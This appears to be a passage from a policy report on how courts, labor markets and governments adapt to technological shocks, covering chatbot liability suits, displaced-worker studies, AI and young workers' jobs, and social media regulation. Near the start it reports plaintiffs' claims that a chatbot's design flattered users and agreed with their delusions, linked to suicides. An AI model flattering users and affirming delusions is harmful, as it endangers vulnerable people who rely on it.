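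Whether ChatGPT is a product matters because strict liability covers products and generally not services. If it is a service, the families have to prove that OpenAI was careless. FIRE argues that a chatbot's answers are more like the contents of a book. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against the publisher of a mushroom guide after two readers relied on it and needed liver transplants. The court reasoned that the book's paper and binding were a product but its ideas were not. Plaintiffs reply that they object to the chatbot's design, including a tendency to flatter users and agree with their delusions.

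Social media plaintiffs have had some success with a similar distinction between design and content. The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot, because users experience a flattering design only through the chatbot's words. But a chatbot, unlike a mushroom guide, can adapt to a frightened user over several months. Even if courts accept the design argument, families still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* points out that many factors influence a suicide, so judges and juries will have to decide causation case by case.

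Limiting frontier capabilities would do little to reduce the number of pending lawsuits, since these concern models that were already in use. But it could keep new kinds of harm from reaching the courts before judges have dealt with the first ones.

### Settlement and insurance

Garcia's case took about 15 months from filing to a reported settlement. Settling can pay a family years before an appeals court would rule, and it spares them a trial. For companies, it can lower costs and keep executives off the witness stand, according to The Straits Times' *Meta settles, leaving Snap sole defendant in new social media trial*. But a private settlement sets no precedent for later cases. It also gives a company that faces many similar suits some control over the law, because the company can settle the cases it expects to lose and appeal the ones it expects to win. The legal scholar Marc Galanter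 described this advantage in 1974.

A settlement also depends on the company's ability to pay. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that Character.AI, which investors had valued at $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The company put its debts at $50 million to $100 million, about the same as its assets, according to Dagens PS' *AI-bolag kollapsar*. A family that won a case against such a company, and established a new legal principle by doing so, might collect very little.

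Insurance deals with that problem and can also reduce accidents. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent inspectors to examine the boilers it insured, in many places long before the state did. For cars, Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory in 1927, decades before *Greenman*. A Columbia University study in 1932 found that people hurt in car accidents usually received some payment if the driver was insured and usually none if he was not.

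Insurance works poorly when the liability rule behind it is bad. A New York commission found in 1910 that only a little over a third of what employers paid for liability insurance reached injured workers. Insurers and lawyers spent much of the rest arguing about fault. Workers' compensation did better because it changed the rule and required insurance at the same time.

AI is harder to insure than boilers because many customers may use the same model. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million loss. The expected total is $100 million a year, so an insurer could charge each firm $10,000 plus expenses. If the losses are independent, claims will stay between about $80 million and $120 million in most years. If every firm relies on one model that fails for all of them once a century, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes $10 billion in the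 year the model fails.

In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that insurers can use to protect themselves from generative AI claims. Insurers set prices largely from past claims, and claims about one model may not predict claims about its successor well. Slower AI progress would give insurers more years of data on each generation of models. A government could require developers to carry insurance, as Massachusetts did with drivers, but the government might have to cover the largest losses itself.

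## How fast workers and regions recover from economic shocks

A worker who loses her job to automation or foreign competition has to adjust on her own, without court-awarded damages. A labor market adapts through many thousands of these individual adjustments. They don't require a vote, so a labor market can start to respond sooner than a legislature can. How long it takes to adapt fully depends on which of several channels people use.

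The quickest way for workers to recover from losing a job is to find a similar one at another firm nearby, which may take weeks or months. Changing occupation takes longer, because the worker may need a year or two of training and loses the value of skills that only the old trade used. Moving to another region can mean selling a house while the neighbors are selling theirs, and leaving relatives who look after the children. Older workers can retire, though many have to wait for a pension. Young people can choose a different trade from the start with little loss, but each year's entrants are only a few percent of the workforce.

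Employers can also shrink an occupation by not replacing the people who leave. Halving employment this way takes decades if people leave only to retire, but two years if 30 percent of workers leave each year, as in some jobs held mostly by young people. The fastest rate at which employment can fall without layoffs therefore differs between occupations.

### Workers who lose a long-held job

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, used state records to follow the quarterly pay of about 23,600 Pennsylvanians from 1974 to 1986. Each had worked for a single employer since at least 1974, and about 9,600 left that employer between 1980 and 1986. Because the records did not give the reason for leaving, Jacobson and his co-authors looked separately at firms whose employment had dropped more than 30 percent below its late-1970s peak, where most people who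 left had probably lost their jobs through no fault of their own.

They treated a worker's pay in any quarter as the sum of her usual pay, the effect of her age and sex, statewide changes in pay, and the effect of losing a job. They estimated the effect of job loss separately for each quarter, from 20 quarters before the loss to 26 quarters after it.

In Pennsylvania, workers' pay began to fall three years before they lost their jobs, as temporary layoffs became more common. Six years after the job loss, workers from shrinking firms earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, or 25 percent of their old pay, and the gap had barely narrowed since the third year. Those who left healthier firms caught up within three to five years, but many of them had probably quit by choice. Manufacturing workers who found another manufacturing job lost 18 to 20 percent, while those who left manufacturing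 lost 38 percent. Workers in a shrinking industry seem to need to move to a growing sector, but that move was associated with the largest losses.

Pennsylvania's figures may be high. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, a study of mass layoffs in Connecticut, found that earnings initially fell by more than 30 percent and were still as much as 15 percent lower after six years. Losses in both states were concentrated among people who drew unemployment benefits, and Pennsylvania had unusually many of them. But the Pennsylvania sample included only people with some earnings in every calendar year, so it left out anyone who never worked again.

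### American towns after the surge in Chinese imports

Economists once expected trade losses to spread thinly across the country as workers left the hardest-hit places. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, tested this by comparing commuting zones, groups of counties where most people both live and work. To measure a zone's exposure, they multiplied each industry's share of local workers by the growth of Chinese imports in that industry and added up the results. If 30 percent of a zone's workers make furniture, China's share of the American furniture market rises by 20 percentage points, and the zone's other industries face no new competition, its exposure is 6 percentage points. Imports can also rise because Americans want more goods, so the economists used China's sales to other rich countries to isolate the growth caused by changes in China.

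The shock leveled off in 2010, but the more exposed zones still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019, when the data end. Import competition reduced the share of people working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, or 55 percent of the total decline over the period. About 86 percent of that loss translated into a lower overall employment rate, so other work replaced only about one in seven of the lost manufacturing jobs. Even after generously estimating shoppers' gains from cheaper goods, Autor and colleagues concluded that average real incomes had fallen outright in a substantial fraction of zones.

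The national total of jobs lost is less certain. MIT's *Q&A* with David Autor puts it at 1 million manufacturing jobs and 2.4 million jobs overall by 2011. Comparing places shows only how much worse the exposed ones did than the others, so economists need further assumptions to estimate a national total.

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) uses records that followed individual workers to separate a place's recovery from that of its people. The table shows how a zone with one standard deviation more exposure differed from other zones. The job figures are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000, and the last row is in percentage points.

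| Change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.84 | −1.38 |
| Other jobs | +0.52 | +3.49 |
| All jobs | −0.32 | +2.11 |
| Share of working-age people with a job | −1.36 | −0.98 |

By 2019 the exposed zones had gained more jobs than other zones. But a smaller share of their people seemed to be working, because their populations had grown too. The 2019 estimate for that share is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Most of the rapid job growth came after 2014. The new jobs went largely to young adults who had been children when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and to immigrants taking their first American jobs. Many of these jobs were in fairly low-paying services such as shops, restaurants and schools.

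People who worked in manufacturing in 2000 did worse. By 2010, their employment rate was nearly a percentage point lower for each standard deviation of exposure. It had mostly caught up by 2019, but often because they took local service jobs. Those who started with low or middling pay were less likely to have moved into the best-paid third of jobs. Exposed workers also became 1.6 percentage points less likely to take a job in another zone, the opposite of what economists had expected. Manufacturing shrank mainly because young men without degrees stopped entering it.

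Anyone who uses this episode as a benchmark has to choose whether to measure the recovery of regional employment or of workers' careers. The number of jobs in a region took somewhat over a decade to recover, but the careers of the workers who bore the shock had not recovered after 19 years, and many of those workers will retire without recovering.

### Brazil's growing losses

Brazil's experience contradicts what *Long Run Effects of Trade Liberalization on Local Labor Markets* (2021) describes as the conventional view, that wage losses and unemployment from trade would fade as workers changed sectors, retired or died. The country cut its tariffs sharply in the early 1990s, and some regions lost much more protection than others because of the industries they had.

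In those regions, earnings in formal jobs (registered jobs with legal protections) fell further and further behind the rest of the country. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics*, found that the effect was three times as large after 20 years as after 10. They think employers gradually invested elsewhere as old equipment wore out, which further reduced the demand for labor and made the regions less attractive to other firms. Too few workers moved away to offset the drop in demand.

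Dix-Carneiro and Kovak report in *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics* that many people in the hard-hit regions were without a job for several years and eventually found unregistered work. This work reduced the harm, and the figures for formal earnings leave out what people made from it. But if a government had waited ten years for these regions to recover before permitting another shock, the regions would have been further behind at the end of the wait than at the start.

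### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

In the 1920s, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, then installed dial telephones and switching machines one city at a time. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) studied 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had changed over by 1940, most of them all at once. After a changeover, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent. This eliminated around 2 percent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T hired.

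Young women who reached working age after AT&T cut operator jobs in their city were just as likely to be employed as those in cities that kept their operators. More of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses. Newspapers in the affected cities also carried about 20 percent more help-wanted ads for typists and waitresses, which suggests employers had found new uses for workers AT&T no longer hired.

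The existing operators fared worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them from one census to the next using family trees on a genealogy website, since many had changed their names when they married. Ten years later, operators over 25 whose city had switched to dial were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job. Of all the former operators still working, roughly one in ten had been pushed into a lower-paying occupation.

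Several conditions helped the younger women. AT&T planned each changeover well ahead and local newspapers reported it, so girls still at school could train for something else. Office work was expanding, but young women's employment did fall after the switch in the cities hit hardest by the Great Depression and in those that depended on manufacturing. The shock was also confined to one occupation. Cashiers, office clerks and customer service representatives each accounted for about 2 percent of American jobs in 2017. Automating all three would be about three times as large a shock, and would remove some of the jobs that displaced workers might otherwise take.

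### Whether slower job loss does less harm

These studies measure the damage from shocks of different sizes, but none isolates the effect of speed, so the existing evidence on speed is indirect. A direct test would compare two similar regions that lost the same share of their jobs, one over three years and the other over twenty.

The economist Per-Anders Edin and colleagues found that Swedes whose occupations gradually shrank between 1986 and 2013 earned 2 to 5 percent less over the whole period than similar workers in other occupations. That is less than Pennsylvania's 25 percent loss, but the Swedish average includes workers who kept their jobs. If a fifth of the workers had lost their jobs and then earned 25 percent less, while the rest lost nothing, the average loss would have been 5 percent.

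Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found in 2011 that American men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs lost earnings equal to 1.4 years of their previous pay if national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. Spreading job losses out might therefore help by keeping unemployment low. The benefit may be smaller than this implies, since Jacobson and colleagues estimated that long-term losses in Pennsylvania would have been only 30 percent lower if the whole state's labor market had been as strong as Philadelphia's.

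The decline of American coal mining is some evidence against slowing economic shocks as a way to prevent their harm. The jobs disappeared over decades, but Autor and colleagues found that the effects on mining regions were similar in kind, though not in size, to those of Chinese imports.

There is little evidence that spreading the same job losses over more years reduces the harm. Slower losses would plausibly let more of the adjustment happen through retirement and young people choosing other careers, and in some economic models, slowing automation is the best policy. But nobody has measured how much harm an extra year would prevent. For a worker who still loses her job, the main benefit may be that fewer people are competing with her for a new one.

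### What trade adjustment assistance achieved

The U.S. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to help workers adjust to import competition, but the eligibility rules were so strict that the government approved no workers until 1969. Congress loosened the rules in 1974. Groups of workers had to petition the Labor Department, where an investigator decided whether imports had contributed to their layoffs. Workers whose petitions succeeded could get paid training and longer income support.

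Trade adjustment assistance reached few of the people hurt by Chinese imports. In a 2013 study, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that disability payments in exposed zones rose more than 30 times as much as adjustment assistance did. Many workers in effect left the labor market on disability benefits instead of retraining.

Evaluations of the training have produced conflicting results. In a 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department, the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed workers and found that participants were still earning less in the fourth year. The economist Benjamin Hyman used the fact that some investigators were more lenient than others, so luck partly decided who got help. He found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although their yearly advantage had faded by the end. Hyman's design is more convincing because people who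 sign up for retraining may have worse prospects in ways that Mathematica's matching could not detect. Four years is also a short time to judge a program that keeps people in class for up to two years.

Wage insurance, a smaller part of the program, paid workers over 50 who took a lower-paying job half the difference in wages for up to two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age cutoff. Eligible workers went back to work sooner and earned more in the following years. Wage insurance might also shorten adjustment to AI, but Congress wrote the program for workers who lost jobs to trade, and the Labor Department's authority to approve new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022.

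Gordon Hanson told the Brookings Institution that help could go to places instead, through larger unemployment payments or tax credits in hard-hit regions, and through training suited to local employers. Such help would also reach newcomers who never lost a factory job. Little research has tested whether this approach reduces the damage from trade.

### Young workers and AI

The most closely watched evidence on AI and jobs comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these records up to June 2026 and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at the firms in their sample grew by about 6 percent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth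 of occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer beginners but did not dismiss more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

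Critics have proposed other causes. Economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). David Deming of Harvard suspects remote work, because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the New York Federal Reserve found that companies were less willing to hire new graduates for jobs that people can do from home, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* points out that graduates' position in the job market was already worsening in 2021.

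Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. They used a slightly different sample, which goes back to 2018:

| What the comparison allows for | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
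| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, remote work explains only a little, and education explains about half. After controlling for all three, the remaining gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This is hard to interpret. Something other than AI may have hurt occupations that employ many graduates, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect.

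The timing is also unclear. The Stanford economists acknowledge that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and they do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. According to Good Morning America, they said in an earlier follow-up that meaningful effects might not have begun until 2024. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes a cause that is still growing more likely. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not what weakened the labor market, because unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees. That is compatible with the ADP data, since AI could close off some entry-level jobs without being the main cause of youth unemployment.

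If AI is responsible, the labor market is adjusting mainly through new entrants, as it did when Chinese imports rose and when dial telephones replaced operators. Between November 2022 and June 2026, 22-to-25-year-olds lost jobs in occupations exposed to AI. Growth in less exposed occupations offset most of that loss, leaving their total employment in the sample 1.9 percent lower, while employment grew in every older age group. The young women whom AT&T no longer needed could become typists and secretaries, but that kind of office work is now among the most exposed to AI.

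## How institutions responded to social media and smartphones

Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media and smartphones have done, whereas a telephone operator who lost her job to a dial exchange knew what had harmed her. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, and Apple began selling the iPhone in June 2007. By 2018, 95 percent of American teenagers had access to a smartphone, according to the Pew Research Center. Britain, the European Union and Australia passed their main platform safety laws between 2022 and 2024.

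Many people call the slow response to social media and smartphones an institutional failure. Vivek Murthy, then US Surgeon General, asked in 2024 why the country had not responded to social media as it had to unsafe cars, planes and food. This criticism is fair for the years when institutions knew of a harm and did little, but less fair for the years when they were slow because nobody could yet show that the harm was real.

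### When people noticed and when the rules came

The table follows one rule for each kind of harm, and two for harm to children.

| Harm | Arrival | Recognition | Rule adopted | Rule applies | Longest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, EU | Facebook, 2004 | Protests over Facebook's Beacon feature, 2007 | General Data Protection Regulation, 2016 | 2018 | Decision, 9 years |
| Elections, EU | Facebook, 2004 | Facebook discloses political ads bought from Russia, 2017 | Digital Services Act, 2022 | 2023 for the largest platforms | Recognition, 13 years |
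| Children, UK | iPhone, 2007 | Article by the psychologist Jean Twenge, 2017 | Online Safety Act, 2023 | 2025 for the main child-safety duties | Recognition, 10 years |
| Children, Australia | iPhone, 2007 | The same article, 2017 | Ban on accounts for under-16s, 2024 | 2025 | Recognition, 10 years |

People noticed the privacy problem quickly, but penalties took far longer. Facebook's Beacon feature told users' friends what they had bought on other websites, and the company apologized within a month. In 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta, Facebook's owner, to pay $25 billion in a case related to that scandal, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). Meta said it would appeal,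 according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

The 13-year figure for elections is misleading because Russia's online campaign aimed at Americans began around 2014. Counted from then, recognition took three years and the decision took five. The alarm also exceeded what the evidence supported. Gregory Eady and colleagues found in 2023 that 1 percent of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 70 percent of exposure to the Russian accounts, and that exposure had no measurable link to changes in attitudes or voting.

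For children, the longest part of the delay depends on which warning is taken as recognition of the problem. The American Academy of Pediatrics warned of "Facebook depression" in 2011, before Twenge argued in *The Atlantic* that smartphones were behind a rise in teenage depression. If recognition is dated to 2011, the decision lag is the longest part, at 12 years in Britain and 13 in Australia.

Schools could act much faster when they wanted to. New York City enforced a school phone ban before the iPhone existed, lifted it in 2015 so that parents could reach their children, and came under a statewide ban in 2025. France passed a national ban in the summer of 2018 and applied it that September. The results have been modest so far. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 30 English schools in 2025 and found that students' mental well-being was no better where phone rules were strict. In Florida,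 David Figlio and Umut Özek found that suspensions rose in the first year of a ban and test scores improved slightly in the second.

The US Congress is the clearest example of slow action. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The House let the bill expire without a vote, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. Some opponents raised the serious objection that cautious companies would remove lawful material that teenagers need, such as advice for gay teenagers.

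### Whether the platforms harmed adolescents

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the best-known case against the platforms, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that smartphones replaced much of children's play and time with friends between about 2010 and 2015, and that this caused much of the rise in their anxiety and depression. In US government surveys, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12 percent in 2010 to 29 percent in 2021. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, the book helped spur Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

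Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski had reached a very different conclusion in 2019, after analyzing surveys of about 355,000 adolescents. They ran the analysis in thousands of reasonable ways, since a researcher who picks only one can easily pick the one with the most dramatic result. Digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and Twenge objected that this figure combined social media with television, and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, Haidt puts the correlation at roughly 0.15 to 0.20.

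If social media use and well-being both follow bell curves, and a group of girls is split evenly into heavier and lighter users, a correlation of 0.06 would put about 52 percent of the heavier users in the unhappier half of the group, compared with 48 percent of the lighter users. With a correlation of 0.20, the figures would be 56 and 44 percent. Even the larger correlation leaves most of the differences in well-being between girls unexplained, but across millions of girls it could mean a great deal of unhappiness.

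These correlations don't show which came first. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in a review of Haidt's book for *Nature* that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more or differently. Experiments avoid this problem. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, which improved their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. In 2024 Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of about the same size, but could not distinguish it from zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had mixed experiments lasting a day, when people may simply miss their apps, with ones lasting weeks.

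Experiments also tend to remove one person from a platform while their friends stay on it, but Haidt's main claim is about what happens when a whole age group moves its social life online. The closest test of that claim comes from Facebook's early years, when the site opened to one college after another. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared colleges before and after Facebook arrived, and found that it worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Most of the students were older than the children the new laws protect.

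The US National Academies concluded in 2023 that research did not show that social media changed adolescent health across the whole population. Together, the studies indicate that social media likely harms some young people, but they do not establish that it caused most of the national rise in depression.

### How much of the delay was slow knowledge

If recognition requires good causal evidence, it could be dated to 2022, when Braghieri and his co-authors published their study. By that standard, Britain took one year to decide and Australia two, which is quick. But governments usually act on weaker evidence when children are at risk, and few parents would want a regulator to wait 15 years for proof that a toy was dangerous.

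Some of the delay in learning about the effects was avoidable. Facebook spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005, and the student health surveys that Braghieri and his co-authors used ended in 2008. Researchers with the same idea and access to the surveys could have had an answer more than a decade earlier.

Companies also had evidence that outsiders did not. An internal Facebook slide from 2019, which *The Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, said Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. According to court filings by American school districts, Meta also shelved a study in which people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed and lonely. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Independent researchers could have begun checking these findings sooner if Meta had published them, though publication would not have settled whether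 Instagram was harmful, since the slide relied on girls' own judgment of what had affected them.

The claim that institutions failed therefore holds best for privacy and for the stalled American bill. It is only partly right for children's mental health, where one failure was that governments did not require companies to share data.

### What Australia's ban changed

In November 2024, Australia's Parliament passed a ban on social media accounts for people under 16, about a week after the government introduced the bill, and gave platforms a year to prepare. Since 10 December 2025, ten large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to prevent such accounts. Children and parents face no penalty.

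Australia's eSafety Commissioner surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children before the ban and about 1,000 of them again in March and April 2026. *Early days, early insights* (2026), the regulator's report, found that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. Use fell much less, from 85.9 to 81.5 percent, according to *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*, a report by 정 and 신 for the South Korean broadcaster SBS. The SBS report also describes a University of Newcastle study of 408 Australian adolescents, in which over 85 percent of those under 16 still used a banned platform every week. Social Media Today cites the regulator's figure of 4.7 million accounts removed, deactivated or restricted, but one child can have several accounts, and some may have been dormant.

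Weak enforcement explains much of the gap. Half of the children who kept an account told the eSafety Commissioner's researchers that the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and another 18 percent said it had guessed their age wrongly. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being. Among parents whose children still used social media, the share who did not know about it rose from 23 to 33 percent. But the share of children who thought that most of their peers used social media fell from 85 to 74 percent. That could reduce use later, because many children join a platform to be with their friends.

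Three months is a short trial, and the survey had no comparison group of children without a ban. So far it is better evidence of how well platforms complied than of what happens to children who leave. Australia's law is in force, but the effect lag has clearly not ended. In October 2026 the communications minister expected the regulator to sue over five platforms, and the government had doubled the maximum fine to A$109.2 million, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. The High Court heard a challenge by Reddit in November and adjourned without a ruling, The Straits Times' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says government* reports.

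Denmark's government agreed on a minimum age of 15 in November 2025, and the lower house of France's parliament voted for one in January 2026, both months before the first Australian evaluation. Australia's example shortened the decision lag in other countries, though it added little knowledge.

### European findings and American verdicts

The EU's Digital Services Act makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. By early December 2026 the European Commission had made 20 preliminary findings of a breach and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission fined the online shops AliExpress €550 million and Temu €200 million, and the social network X €120 million. X's fine, the first under the act, was partly for blocking researchers' access to data. No social network had yet paid a fine under the act for addictive design.

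The European Commission opened its investigation of Meta in May 2024 and reached a preliminary finding in July 2026 that the design of Instagram and Facebook was addictive. In November it told TikTok to change its feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). By then, 52 members of the European Parliament had complained that American courts were faster. A Commission spokesman replied that the American case had taken three years and would "take effect in ten", according to Eunews (2026).

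His comparison is unfair to the Americans. The states that sued Meta in October 2023 settled in August 2026, eight days into a trial. Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, but California's attorney general said the changes to its apps would come within months, according to Texas Public Radio's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The changes include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Europe had a preliminary finding after about two years but still no binding decision. Florida refused to join the settlement because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak, according to the Free Speech Center.

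Private lawsuits have moved at a similar speed. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a 20-year-old woman who had sued in 2023, and awarded her $6 million. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A second trial ended in early November when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Jones, 2026) reports that the next trials are due to begin in March 2027. In a separate case over harm to children, New Mexico won penalties that eventually reached $942 million.

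The Los Angeles verdict does not settle the scientific dispute. A platform could have a tiny average effect on teenagers and still badly harm one girl who used it all day. The plaintiff had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. Because of Section 230, jurors had to disregard the posts and videos she saw.

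### Finding out sooner with AI

Facebook passed a billion users in 2012, eight years after it opened, and ChatGPT grew much faster. Large studies of how smartphones and social media affected adolescents became common only about a decade after the iPhone. By then the products had changed. The students in Braghieri's study, for example, used Facebook on computers, and at first it had no news feed.

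If evidence of harm from AI also took ten years and a new generation of models appeared each year, halving the pace of AI would reduce the number of generations released before the evidence arrived from ten to five. Getting the evidence in two years would reduce it to two, even without slowing AI. Facebook opened to colleges gradually, so researchers could compare colleges that had access with those that didn't yet, whereas OpenAI released ChatGPT to the general public all at once. A company could offer a new companion chatbot in some randomly chosen regions a few months before others and let independent researchers compare the two groups.

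Australia has begun to ask companies for information earlier. Its Digital Duty of Care law, which Parliament passed in November 2026, covers AI chatbots as well as social media. *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* (Goel, 2026) reports that platforms must assess their risks at least once a year and notify the regulator before making significant changes that could create new risks. Companies will write these assessments themselves, so the regulator will need staff who can tell when one is wrong. Some harms will also take years to appear whatever the law requires. For example, it would take at least ten years to learn whether children who confide in a chatbot at age ten have fewer friends at twenty.

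## Whether crises and generational turnover speed adaptation

Australia's Parliament passed its ban on children's social media accounts in about a week, 17 years after the first iPhone. In 1993 the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from paleontology. A policy hardly changes for years or decades, then changes drastically within months. If most adaptation lags follow this pattern, their length depends more on how long a legislature waits to start than on how fast it can work.

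### Why policies stay put and then jump

Congress can deal seriously with only a few problems at a time. It leaves the rest to specialized committees, agencies and interest groups, most of which are comfortable with the existing policy. When a scandal or disaster changes how people see an issue, politicians who had ignored it hold hearings, and the hearings attract publicity, which attracts more politicians. Baumgartner (2012) argues in *Discrediting the Status Quo* that a large change is unlikely without an alternative that many people already accept. Defenders of the old policy can usually say that it has proved itself over time and that replacing it is too risky.

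His evidence is US federal spending between 1947 and 2008, divided into about sixty categories, which gives almost 4,000 yearly changes. The vast majority were between a 5 percent cut and a 15 percent increase, but many were drastic, and he grouped all increases above 150 percent to keep the graph readable.

A bell curve would not produce this pattern. Suppose the changes followed a bell curve with an average of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10, so that only two thirds lay between −5 and +15 percent. An increase of more than 55 percent would then occur about once in 3.5 million changes, and a sample of 4,000 would almost certainly contain none. Yearly changes in total federal spending since 1791 show a similar pattern. Of 197 changes, three were cuts of more than half and five were increases of more than 150 percent. Wars explain many of these, but spending in individual categories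 kept jumping after 1947, when total spending was much steadier.

*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) reports a common pattern in the budgets of many Western democracies. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?* (Epp and Baumgartner) reports that removing several possible distortions from the American figures changed the overall shape of the distribution only slightly.

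The shape alone does not prove the theory, though. *Heavy-Tailed Policy Changes*, a summary of a statistical paper, objects that researchers assume the inputs to policy always vary by about the same amount, whereas the spread of answers to opinion surveys changes over time. If calm and turbulent years alternate, even a government that responded in exact proportion to events would make mostly small changes and a few huge ones. Budgets are also an indirect guide to regulation, because a law that transforms an industry may cost the government very little.

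### A drug law in eight and a half months

In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a raspberry-flavored liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. More than a hundred people died, many of them children with sore throats.

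The first reports reached the American Medical Association on 11 October. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists, who traced the bottles through sales slips and salesmen and recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that the agency had the power to do this only because of the product's name. Selling an untested poison as medicine was otherwise legal, but the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it contained none, so the agency could seize it as misbranded.

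President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, 257 days after the first reports. It required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. According to the FDA, the bill had languished in Congress for five years, and Ballentine adds that legislators had settled most of their disagreements before anyone died. The deaths therefore sped a nearly finished bill through its last stage. Congress would probably have needed much longer to write one from scratch.

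Something similar happened with thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe took for morning sickness. More than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. Frances Kelsey of the FDA had used the agency's powers under the 1938 act to keep the drug off the American market. When *The Washington Post* reported her story in July 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill was already before Congress, and President Kennedy signed a version of it less than three months later.

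| Event | Response | Time between them | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reports of sulfanilamide deaths, October 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | 8.5 months | A bill five years old |
| *Washington Post* article on thalidomide, July 1962 | Drug Amendments, October 1962 | 3 months | Kefauver's bill of 1961 |
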